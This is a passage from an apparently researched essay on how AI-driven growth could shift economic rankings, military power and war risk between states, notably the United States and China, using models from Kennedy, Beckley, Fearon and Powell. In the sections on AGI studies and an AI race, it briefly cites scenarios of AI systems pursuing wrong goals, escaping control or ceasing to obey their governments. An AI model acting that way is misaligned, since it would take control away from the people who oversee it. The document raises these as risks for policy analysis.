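|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Only the office country | 2 | 1.33 |
| Both | 2 | 4 |

If only the office country has the AI, it ends up 50% larger. If both have it, the factory country ends up twice as large. AI has made the office country's speciality abundant everywhere, so physical production now limits both economies. The office country would have to double its factories, power stations and mines to catch up.

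The real United States and China are less specialised than this, and AI is neither free nor unlimited. As long as computing power is scarce, a country's chips limit how much work its AI can do, which favours the United States. China still depends on foreign technology for computing power. Lu expects China's trade deficit in AI products to narrow as Chinese companies replace imports, but the progress he cites is in older types of chip, memory and packaging.

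Office workers whose jobs AI took over could also move into physical work, and the United States has more of them. But they would need somewhere to work, and American companies are building less of almost everything except data centres. According to Furman, spending on factory construction fell by 22% over the past year after adjusting for costs. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. AI itself also faces physical limits. Van Nieuwerburgh considers reliable power and suitable sites as important to its expansion as better models and chips.

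The United States therefore gains most if knowledge work remains the bottleneck, or if it can keep enough computing power out of China's reach. China gains most if good AI spreads quickly and factories and power stations remain slow to build. Robots that could build more robots would make today's factories less important, but China would start with most of the world's new robots and much of the industry that makes their parts.

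### Does having the best model matter?

Furman told Sweet (2026), in *Who'll win AI race?*, that he doesn't think the AI race between the United States and China has a finish line. He compares the leading AI companies to carmakers raising a car's top speed from 300 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers would care, but most people would be happy with 100. He expects the best models to matter for cybersecurity, military espionage and some advanced research, while a growing share of users can manage with much worse ones.

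Furman also doubts that one company will dominate AI as Facebook dominated social networking. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but someone who uses one chatbot loses nothing when a friend uses another, and switching is easy. He expects each country to learn from and copy the other's advances. Where the leading companies are based would still affect who owns the valuable shares, and so who becomes rich.

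Prices partly support this view. Baker (2026), in *The Silicon Valley-Chinese AI Football Game is Tied 28-28*, says Chinese models have come close to the leading American ones, and passed them in some areas, while usually costing less than a fifth as much. A Chinese manufacturer that can do most of its office work with a cheap local model loses little by not having the most capable American one.

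A short lag in using AI would also have little effect on the ranking at ordinary growth rates. If Chinese firms always adopted each improvement six months after American ones, the US economy would grow relative to China's by a total of 2.5% at 5% annual growth and 14% at 30%. A six-month lag alone would double America's lead only if the US economy were growing by about 80% a year.

Furman's comparison with cars works best for tasks that existing models already do well. It works less well where a slightly better model can do a whole job but a slightly worse one still needs a person to check everything, because that person remains a bottleneck. His exception for advanced research might also be the most important case, if the best models make AI research much faster and copying does not keep pace.

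### Closer contests

Small differences in growth can change the ranking of economies that are similar in size. According to iFeng, the IMF puts Japan's GDP at $4.34 trillion in 2026, Britain's at $4.27 trillion and India's at $4.06 trillion. To pass Japan, Britain has to gain only 1.6% on it and India 6.9%. The IMF expects both to do so in 2027, though in April it had expected Britain to take until 2029.

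A year of unusually strong AI investment could change the ranking of these three countries, but so could a modest rise in the yen, because the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes that inflation-adjusted exchange rates stay at their August 2026 levels.

Germany is further ahead of India, with a consensus GDP forecast of about $5.4 trillion for 2026, a third more than India's, according to FocusEconomics. India would pass it by 2031 on the IMF's April forecasts, according to Springboard India's *World Economic Outlook, 2026*. To do so, India's GDP would have to grow about 5.7 percentage points a year faster than Germany's in dollar terms. In the IMF's high case, AI raises the European Union's GDP by 1.4% more than emerging Asia's over ten years, which would delay India's passing Germany by about six weeks. Only a much larger boost from AI, or a long lag in India's adoption of it,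 would keep Germany ahead for long.

Small economies can grow very fast and still remain far smaller than the largest ones. Taiwan's GDP is a little under $1 trillion at market rates, so it would need about 350 points of extra growth to match the United States. That would take 32 years, even if Taiwan kept its exceptional 2026 growth lead over the United States of 11 points a year.

Singapore's GDP was about $660 billion in the IMF's April figures. To match the United States in ten years, it would have to grow by about 51% a year, even if American growth stayed at 2.3%. That would raise its output more than sixtyfold on an island smaller than New York City. Singapore could run AI systems there, but it would have to import nearly all the energy and materials for that much production or build its factories abroad. Building abroad would raise its GNI rather than its GDP.

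## Does a larger economy make a state more powerful, and how soon?

A larger economy helps a state win long wars. But governments need years to turn output into military strength, and they may never be able to use much of that strength against a rival with nuclear weapons. Despite these limits, people who argue about economic rankings usually assume that the state with the largest economy is also the most powerful.

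### Production and long wars

The historian Paul Kennedy made the best-known case for linking wealth to power in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), which follows the leading states from 1500 onwards. He found a "very strong correlation" between how much each side could produce and who won the major coalition wars. In a war that lasts for years, both sides lose most of the ships, guns and aircraft they began with, and the side that replaces them faster eventually wears the other down. Surprise or a brilliant general can still decide a single campaign.

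The Second World War fits this pattern only because it was long. Kennedy cites an estimate that in 1937 the United States had about 42% of the world's war-making potential, Germany and the Soviet Union 14% each, Britain 10% and France 4%. Britain and France together matched Germany's potential, yet Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. Over the next five years Germany lost the war to a coalition with about three times the potential of Germany, Italy and Japan combined.

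Kennedy's finding concerns coalitions, so a country whose economy becomes the largest may gain little if the states opposing it still produce more together. He also warned against crude economic determinism, since geography, morale and skill in battle affect who wins. His forecast was only partly right. He expected production to keep shifting away from both superpowers. The Soviet economy did collapse, but Japan, which he expected to gain, soon stalled.

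### The cost of a large population

The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that GDP is a gross figure. In *The Power of Nations* (2018), he argues that a state can use abroad only what is left after it has fed, policed and protected its own people. A poor country with a huge population may have little left. Beckley uses a rough substitute for this remainder:

power ≈ GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population.

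If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, it counts as a quarter as powerful.

Beckley's standard example is nineteenth-century China, which had a vast economy and army but lost wars to Britain, France and Japan. On Maddison's figures, China's GDP was nearly twice Britain's in 1870, but its income per head was only a sixth as high, so Beckley's measure makes Britain about three times as powerful. The measure does less well with the First Opium War of 1839–42, which Britain won easily with a small expeditionary force. It makes China twice as powerful as Britain in 1820, and if the ratio changed steadily between 1820 and 1870, it would make the two countries about equal in 1840.

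Beckley tested the measure on wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years. It predicted their outcomes more accurately than GDP alone or the standard index of national capabilities, which combines figures such as population, steel production and troop numbers. He also substituted it for the usual measures in recent studies from leading journals, and most of the studies' models then fitted the data better. The measure is still a crude guide, because a state can lose to a weaker opponent that cares more about the war, as the United States did in Vietnam.

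China has about four times as many people as the United States, so by this measure it would need twice America's GDP to be equally powerful. On the IMF's October 2026 figures, the United States scores about nine times as high as China at market exchange rates and about twice as high at PPP. To match the American score in ten years at market rates, China's economy would have to grow about 11 percentage points a year faster than America's, compared with 4.2 points to match its GDP. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026), part of an Australian index of power in Asia, applies Beckley's formula to PPP forecasts for 2035, but gives the result a weight of only 0.83%.

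Growth from AI might change the balance of power more than the same growth from a rising population, because machines would do the additional work without adding people to support. Suppose a country produces 100 units of output and needs 80 to support its people. If AI doubled output and those needs stayed the same, the surplus would rise from 20 to 120. If the amount going to the population doubled too, the surplus would rise only to 40. The second case is probably closer to what would happen in a democracy, where voters would expect a share of the gains.

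### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding asks why some countries became more productive than others during past industrial revolutions. He finds that the states that rose had spread general-purpose technologies most widely, even when other states had invented them. Nearly every industry can use a general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine or electricity.

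One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century, when Germany was ahead in chemicals, the most advanced new industry, and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. Ding argues that the United States became the productivity leader because it used machine tools across far more of its economy. British engineers had invented many of the early machine tools. American firms used them to make interchangeable parts for guns, then sewing machines and bicycles, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who could put the machines to work in ordinary factories.

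If AI follows this pattern, the country whose firms adopt it most widely will gain more than the one with the best laboratory. But Ding's cases took several decades, and none involved a technology that could do the engineers' work or improve itself. If AI research accelerates as some of the growth models suggest, developing the technology first could matter more than it did with machine tools.

In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, Ding said that his book does not offer an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power. It examines how technology helped Britain lead in productivity, if technology drove its rise. He expects a country that outgrows its rivals for long enough to gain military and political influence eventually.

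### How long does it take to arm?

The United States waited decades to turn its economic lead into military power. Its economy matched Britain's by about 1870, but in 1890 it had 39,000 soldiers and sailors to Britain's 420,000, by Kennedy's figures. Kennedy noticed such lags repeatedly. Rising states often prefer getting rich to buying weapons, and they arm later, when they have more interests abroad to protect.

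Once a government decides to arm, the change can be much faster. In Kennedy's figures, the United States produced $1.5 billion worth of arms in 1940, a quarter of Germany's output. In 1943 it produced $37.5 billion, 2.7 times Germany's output. US arms production doubled about every eight months, faster than total output grows in most models of explosive growth, mainly because existing industry switched to war work.

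Armed strength also lags behind spending because it accumulates. A navy consists of ships built over the past thirty years, and a sudden rise in GDP pays only for new ones. A simple model captures this:

yearly change in armed strength = military spending − 10% of existing strength.

Suppose two equal countries both grow at 2% a year and spend the same share of GDP on their armed forces. The table shows one country's size relative to the other if it starts growing 10 percentage points faster, or if it keeps growing at 2% and triples its military share.

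| Years | Economy, with faster growth | Armed strength, with faster growth | Armed strength, with triple the military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

For about the first 16 years, tripling the share of GDP spent on the military adds more strength than growing 10 percentage points faster. A state that falls behind economically can therefore hold its military position for more than a decade if it devotes more of its GDP to the military. Tripling is a large increase but has precedents. A country that spends 3% of GDP would go to 9%, roughly what the United States spent in the 1960s.

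The model assumes that money turns into working forces immediately, so it overstates the power of a fast-growing state. The political scientist James Fearon describes the missing steps in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND. If an AI system worked out how to make drone swarms fight extremely well, engineers would still have to design factories and production processes, and then officers would have to reorganise units, train people and run exercises. Each step would involve thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests.

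Automated production could shorten some of these steps. A factory run by robots would not have to recruit and train workers, and might switch from making delivery drones to making military ones by loading new designs. Robots that built more robots would also let a government expand arms production while taking less from consumers. Testing weapons and learning how to use them would speed up less, at least while people command the forces. Fearon thinks AI's most important military effect may be to make one country's arms industry far more efficient than any other's, but he expects that to depend more on politics and organisation than on the AI.

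### Would nuclear weapons still deter?

Fearon argues more broadly that even an enormous economic lead would give a state little military advantage over a nuclear-armed one. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat a country's army to reach and destroy its cities, so safety depended on the relative size of armies and of the economies behind them. Nuclear weapons let the losing side destroy the winner's cities. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7% of America's population, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

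He compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent. Economic growth does not strengthen that resolve, so it gives a state limited power to coerce a nuclear rival over vital interests.

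To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its opponent's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment, using thousands of pieces of equipment in an operation nobody could rehearse. Even if an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, it would need a 99.97% chance of destroying each weapon.

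Even if the attacker had a perfect missile defence, the threatened state could use decoys, smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's cities or put them on underwater drones. Russia has already developed such a drone, the nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon concedes that AI capable of controlling people's minds would defeat his argument, but considers that fanciful.

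Others expect AI to overturn nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superhuman AI could compress decades of military research into a few years. Better sensors might then find submarines, tiny drones might sabotage launchers, and missile defence might improve greatly. Fearon answers that the threatened state would respond to each of these advances. The two mainly disagree about whether that state could respond in time.

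Explosive growth would strengthen Aschenbrenner's case, because the leader could build huge numbers of sensors and interceptors while the other state was still designing its countermeasures. But the leader would still be risking its own cities on an untested system. A country with a small arsenal in known locations has more to fear than one with submarines at sea. In the same collection, Miles Brundage and Karl Mueller raise a different objection to relying on deterrence, which is that a government may attack first if it merely believes its deterrent is about to fail.

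Nuclear weapons also protect only the states that have them and, less reliably, their allies. Fearon expects better targeting and cyberattacks to help early users of AI take or defend territory against states without that protection, as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He guesses that AI would favour defenders overall, since attackers have to cross open ground. But he allows that a state could gain a great deal, at least briefly, if it could disable its opponent's communications while protecting its own.

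### How studies of AGI treat growth

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and asks how it could change the balance between the United States and China. It names five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the world's information;
- new military capabilities;
- AI systems that pursue the wrong goals or escape control on a large scale;
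- political effects that follow from AGI.

Growth is only one of the five, and some of the others could work against it. A country might grow quickly by giving AI systems control of its factories and armed forces, then lose power if those systems stopped obeying it. Rapid automation might also put so many people out of work that the government had less attention and money for foreign policy.

CNAS argues that AGI would not automatically make a state dominant. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that this would sometimes be unworkable. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which would make sense only if a leader's advantage can be copied.

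*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), describes eight possible futures. It assumes that AGI is possible and transformative. After interviewing 26 experts, the researchers chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. Growth supports American power most clearly in "The New '90s", in which the United States creates AGI more than a year before anyone else and other countries are years behind in applying it. Research speeds up, the economy grows massively, and the gains add to America's military strength.

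Other scenarios show different ways that advances in technology could fail to make a state more powerful. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China both build AGI and become roughly equal in economic and military strength, so America loses its current advantage. In "Authoritarian Advantage", China uses AI and industrial robots more widely than the United States, whose government is preoccupied with unemployment and unrest and slows the economy by trying to bring manufacturing home. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI becomes so cheap that companies and armed groups gain power at the expense of both states.

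Pavel and colleagues give no growth rates for any of these futures, so they assume that faster growth produces military power without showing how much growth would be enough or how long it would take. RAND's model of competing blocs does calculate the gap in income per person, but it leaves out armed force. The 1990s are also an odd precedent for dominance through growth, because the United States became the only superpower when the Soviet Union collapsed. On Maddison's figures, the American share of world GDP was 22% in 1973 and 21% in 2001.

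## How would rapid shifts in economic size affect war and cooperation?

A rapid shift in economic size could lead to a war that neither side wants, because a state that will soon be much stronger cannot credibly promise to treat its rivals well later. Even a slower shift could stop states from making deals that would benefit both sides.

### Why refuse a profitable deal?

The balance of power is the distribution of strength among states. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism, Kenneth Waltz argued that states arm or form alliances to prevent any one of them from becoming dominant, since no world government protects the weak. The same insecurity limits cooperation because states worry about relative gains, which are what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rivals gain. Even when a deal is profitable, a state has to consider whether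 its partner will gain more and later use the difference against it.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, defended this view against scholars who thought international institutions could overcome most obstacles to cooperation. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

*U* = *V* − *k* × (*W* − *V*),

where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its partner's gain and *k* is how much it minds falling behind. He expected *k* to be higher between old enemies than between allies. The state accepts the deal if *W*/*V* is below 1 + 1/*k*. With *k* at 0.5, it lets its partner gain up to three times as much as it does, and with *k* at 2, only one and a half times as much.

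If AI made both gains ten times larger, the ratio *W*/*V* would stay the same and so would the decision. Agreement becomes harder if AI makes the gains more unequal, or if governments care more about small leads because they expect them to grow.

Powell (1991) argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* that states care about relative gains because a stronger partner might attack, not necessarily for their own sake. Relative gains therefore matter only when a state can turn them into force with acceptable losses. Suppose a deal gives one state 3 and its partner 5, and the partner's extra strength would let it seize 10 by force. If the partner would lose 12 by fighting, it has no reason to attack, and the first state can safely accept the deal. If the partner would lose only 6, the first state should refuse.

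Fast unequal growth could let a state that pulls ahead seize more in a war, and automated armies might reduce losses for the country that has them. War between nuclear powers would probably still be very destructive, so Powell's argument implies that states without nuclear weapons have more reason to worry about a rival's gains.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains is a serious obstacle to cooperation between two states but a much smaller one among many. Suppose a state cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of all the others, and a deal gives it 3, its partner 5, and any other states nothing. If its partner is the only other state, the deal leaves it 2 behind. If there are two others, their average gain is 2.5, so it comes out 0.5 ahead. With ten others, it comes out 2.5 ahead.

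Snidal's result weakens when a few states dominate. If the state gives its partner more than 60% of the weight in the average, it again loses from the deal. AI would therefore make relative gains more important if it lifted the United States and China far above everyone else, and less important if many countries grew quickly. In a later exchange with Grieco and Powell (1993), Snidal offered another proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disputed.

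A world with a larger number of powerful states is not necessarily safer, however. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that bargaining among three states can end in war even if they know each other's strength and can keep their promises, conditions that are enough for peace between two states.

### Does overtaking cause war?

According to power transition theory, war becomes more likely when a dissatisfied state catches up with the dominant one. A. F. K. Organski, who proposed the theory in 1958, argued that industrialization changes the distribution of power faster than the international order can adjust. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin added that a growing state challenges the existing rules and borders once it expects to gain more than it would lose. Major wars have often determined which states set the new rules.

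Some evidence links shifts in power to war. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), believed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, in which a state attacks to stop a rival from becoming stronger. Organski and Jacek Kugler later found that wars among the strongest states broke out only when one was overtaking another, although about half of those cases did not lead to war.

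But in several of the cases described earlier, one country's economy overtook another's without causing a war between them. The United States passed Britain in the nineteenth century, Japan passed Britain in the 1960s and China passed Japan in 2010. Powell (1996) offers a reason why equal size need not be dangerous. In his model, the risk of war depends on how far the division of territory and other benefits differs from the division of power. Two equal states that already share the benefits equally have little to gain from fighting, while a state that has become much stronger without getting a larger share has a reason to use force.

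The First World War shows that GDP can be a poor guide to what governments fear. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because Russia's military power was growing. Yet on Maddison's figures, Germany's economy grew by 2.8% a year between 1870 and 1913, faster than the 2.4% in the territory that became the Soviet Union. Fearon adds that German leaders seem to have hoped Russia would back down, so fear of its future strength probably made them more willing to gamble without causing the war by itself.

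Past overtakings also provide little evidence about a much faster one. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare", which limits how many past wars they can explain. AI could make such shifts more common.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things both sides value, so there is normally some peaceful division that both would prefer to fighting. A commitment problem arises when a state that will be stronger later cannot credibly promise to keep to that division. Fearon stresses that the declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to invade, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger.

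A simple example shows how large the shift in power must be. Two states divide a prize worth 1 a year, forever. A payment next year is worth a fraction *δ* of the same payment today. If they fight now, the rising state wins with probability *p*. From next year on, its chance is *p* + Δ. The winner keeps the whole prize, and the war costs the declining and rising states *c*_D and *c*_R a year. If the declining state fights now, it can expect a total of

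(1 − *p* − *c*_D) / (1 − *δ*).

To prevent this, the rising state can give up the whole prize this year. From next year, it will accept no less than it could get by fighting then, which is *p* + Δ − *c*_R a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + *δ* × (1 − *p* − Δ + *c*_R) / (1 − *δ*)

to the declining state. It prefers to fight now if the first amount exceeds the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* and cancelling terms gives

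*δ*Δ > (1 − *δ*)*p* + *c*_D + *δc*_R.

This matches the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006), where bargaining fails when power shifts in one period by more than the states save by not fighting.

Suppose *δ* is 0.9, the rising state now has a 40% chance of winning, and each side's costs are 0.1 a year. The right-hand side is then 0.23, so war becomes unavoidable if the rising state's chance rises by more than about 26 percentage points in a year. Fighting now is worth 5 to the declining state. If the rising state's chance will rise by 20 points, waiting is worth up to 5.5, so a deal is possible. If it will rise by 30 points, waiting is worth at most 4.6, so the declining state attacks, even though peace would give the two states 10 in total and war only 8.

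The threshold of 26 points assumes that the rising state passes on to the declining state everything both sides save by avoiding a later war. In Fearon's version, the rising state keeps those savings, and the declining state gets only what it could have won by fighting later. With the same numbers, the threshold falls to about 6 points. For shifts between 6 and 26 points, peace depends on the rising state asking for less than it could get.

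### Why speed matters

If power shifts slowly, the rising state has more time to compensate its rival. It can hand over the whole prize for several years before it becomes strong enough to demand better terms. When the rise is spread evenly over *n* years, war is unavoidable if

*δ*^*n* × (*p* + Δ − *c*_R) > *p* + *c*_D.

The table uses the same numbers as before.

| Length of the rise | Smallest rise that makes war unavoidable | Rising state's final chance of winning |
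|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 26 points | 66% |
| 2 years | 32 points | 72% |
| 3 years | 39 points | 79% |
| 4 years | 46 points | 86% |
| 5 years | 55 points | 95% |
| 6 years or more | None | – |

If a rising state's chance of winning a war grows from 40% to 80%, war is unavoidable if the change takes three years, but not if it takes four. Over six years or more, the rising state could become certain to win and there would still be a deal that both sides preferred to war.

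If a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two economies' combined output, a rising state with a 40% chance has an economy two-thirds the size of its rival's. If the rival's economy stayed the same size, the rising state's would have to grow by about 26% in a year to reach Fearon's threshold. To make every deal impossible over four years, it would have to grow by about 75% a year. A growth lead of 9 percentage points a year, like China's over Japan, would raise the rising state's chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in the first year.

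On this rough measure, even the fastest recorded cases of one economy overtaking another fall far short of either threshold, but some simulations of advanced AI exceed the lower one. Armies grow more slowly than economies, so the actual shift in power would usually be slower than the shift in GDP. However, a new weapon or successful cyberattack could change the military balance within months without any change in GDP.

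Slower growth could also lead to war through the cost of defence. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the expense of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In Powell's model, if both sides are patient and attackers have no advantage, at least one side prefers war when fighting would destroy less than the two spend on arms. If each spent 9% of its resources on arms, war would have to destroy less than 9% of their combined resources for this to happen. A major war between large economies would almost certainly destroy more, so this is a weaker reason to expect war than a sudden shift in power.

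### What if the prize grows too?

AI might also enlarge the prize the two states are dividing. Suppose it is worth 1 this year and, if there is peace, *G* a year from next year on. If war would destroy the growth and leave the winner with only 1 a year, the threshold for unavoidable war rises by *G* − 1. With a prize 20% larger, the rising state's chance of winning would have to increase by 46 points in a year, instead of 26, to make war unavoidable. With a prize 35% larger, it would have to increase by more than 60 points, which is impossible because it starts at 40%. There is then always a deal that both states would prefer to war.

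However, if the winner would enjoy the same growth, and the costs of war grew with the prize, the threshold would become

*c*_D + *c*_R + (1 − *δ*)(*p* + *c*_D) / (*δG*).

Doubling the prize lowers this from 26 points to 23. The rising state can offer this year's prize to keep the peace, but that offer matters less when most of the value lies in the future.

A war over AI could resemble either case. Fighting around Taiwan might wreck the factories that make most advanced chips, which would set everyone back, and both sides would lose the growth. But a state that captured working data centres, or copied its rival's AI before attacking, could keep much of that growth.

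Even when war would destroy the growth, a larger prize makes peace more likely only if the rising state shares it. If the rising state kept everything it could, as in Fearon's version, the threshold would stay at about 6 points no matter how large the prize became. Forecasts that AI will make the world far richer therefore don't by themselves show that it will make the world more peaceful.

### Would governments fight over AI?

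In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply these ideas to competition between the United States and China. They warn that a state could lose the race, that the race could cause a war, and that people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They acknowledge that faster growth could also ease conflicts over scarce resources and that AI could help states monitor agreements.

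*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains why the commitment problem could be unusually severe. States that break treaties today risk losing trade and allies. A country that gained a decisive lead through superintelligence would have little reason to fear those losses, so other countries would have little reason to trust its earlier promises to share the benefits. The essay estimates that the first country to build superintelligence would have a better-than-even chance of gaining such a lead, but it offers no calculation, and earlier sections describe many ways a lead could disappear.

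Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Superintelligence does not exist yet, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might fail to stop a rival's programme. China and the United States could bomb each other's data centres, but both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war to stop research that looks harmless.

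The first of these reasons is the least durable, because governments will find AI harder to dismiss as it becomes more capable. Rendall and colleagues expect preventive war to become more likely if a rival's AI is clearly improving itself rapidly. They also point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. The difficulty of destroying an AI programme is a better reason for doubt, because engineers would still know how to rebuild it.

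In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise a related objection to the whole theory, that it doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. In the example above, a war settles the division forever. Suppose instead that it did so for a limited time, after which both sides returned to the terms they would have had without war. If the rival's chance of winning was about to rise by 30 percentage points, the declining state would prefer war to the best available deal only if the results lasted at least about nine years. An attack that delayed a rival's AI programme by a year or two would therefore not be worthwhile.

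War could also start over something other than AI. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, whose status is already in dispute, more likely to turn into war. Taiwan's chip factories make the island both valuable in itself and a source of future strength, so conceding it would leave the other side better able to demand more. Powell gives the Golan Heights in 1967 as another example of such territory.

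The race to superintelligence may be less advanced than many Americans think. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to get there first, and they point out that the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China. They worry that talk of a race could start one. Public behaviour is weak evidence about whether a secret programme exists, but it gives both governments a reason to check before assuming that the other is racing.

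### How could states keep agreements possible?

The most direct remedy is for the rising state to share its gains. But if it promises annual payments, it can stop paying once it is stronger, and its rival may then be too weak to object. Sharing is more credible if it gives the rival something the rising state cannot easily take back. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which reduced the rivals' temptation to attack.

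The rising state can benefit from limiting its own advantage. In the example, war becomes avoidable if the rising state gives away enough of its new strength that its chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points instead of 30. It can then expect a total between 4.5 and 5, compared with 3 if its rival attacks now. An AI leader could do something similar by letting rivals install advanced chips in their own data centres. But chips become outdated within a few years, so the leader would have to keep supplying new ones or help its rivals make them.

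Transfers that strengthen the recipient are safer in small steps. Powell finds that states bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger can avoid war if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. If war would destroy a fifth of what they are dividing, war becomes certain only if a concession shifts the chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. One shipment of chips would be a small concession, but a copy of an AI system that could automate AI research might be a very large one.

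Safety research is easier to share because sharing it doesn't have to change the balance of power much. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to publish AI safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing may be harder with AI, because a method that makes a system follow instructions more reliably can also make it more useful to an army or a factory.

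States could also agree to slow AI development. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals for a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI development, or for a single international project modelled on the 1946 plans to control atomic energy. They doubt that a ban could last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. But even a temporary delay can help, since spreading a 40-point shift over four years instead of three makes a peaceful deal possible in the example.

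Openness about AI capabilities would reduce the risk that both sides expect to win. If war has costs of 0.1 for each state, the two can disagree about their chances of winning by up to 20 percentage points and still find a division that both prefer to war. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon explains that Japan could not correct Russia's view without revealing its plans and weakening its attack. AI developers would face a similar difficulty if they had to reveal their methods to prove what their systems can do.

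The LessWrong essay notes that outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images but cannot see which algorithms it runs. Rendall and colleagues add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and that a state might enter a crisis without knowing that its computers had already been hacked. Inspections could reduce all of these uncertainties and correct mistaken fears, but they may encourage an attack if they reveal that a rival is about to pull far ahead.

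Doubt about whether the shift will happen can make a declining state wait rather than fight now. Suppose a rival's chance of winning might rise by 40 percentage points next year or might not change. If the rival offered the best possible terms, the declining state would fight now only if it thought the rise was more than 64% likely. If the declining state expected the worst terms, as in Fearon's version, it would fight now if it thought the rise was more than 14% likely.

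Uncertainty about who will lead gives both sides a reason to agree in advance to share the gains. Suppose the leader will get 90% of the gains and the follower 10%, and a government values each doubling of its share equally. It would prefer an equal split unless it thought its own chance of leading was above 73%. Two evenly matched states could therefore agree while the outcome was uncertain, but probably not after one had pulled clearly ahead, and not if both were overconfident. They would also need to start carrying out the agreement early, for example by building data centres in both countries, because the eventual leader would have the strongest reason to abandon it.
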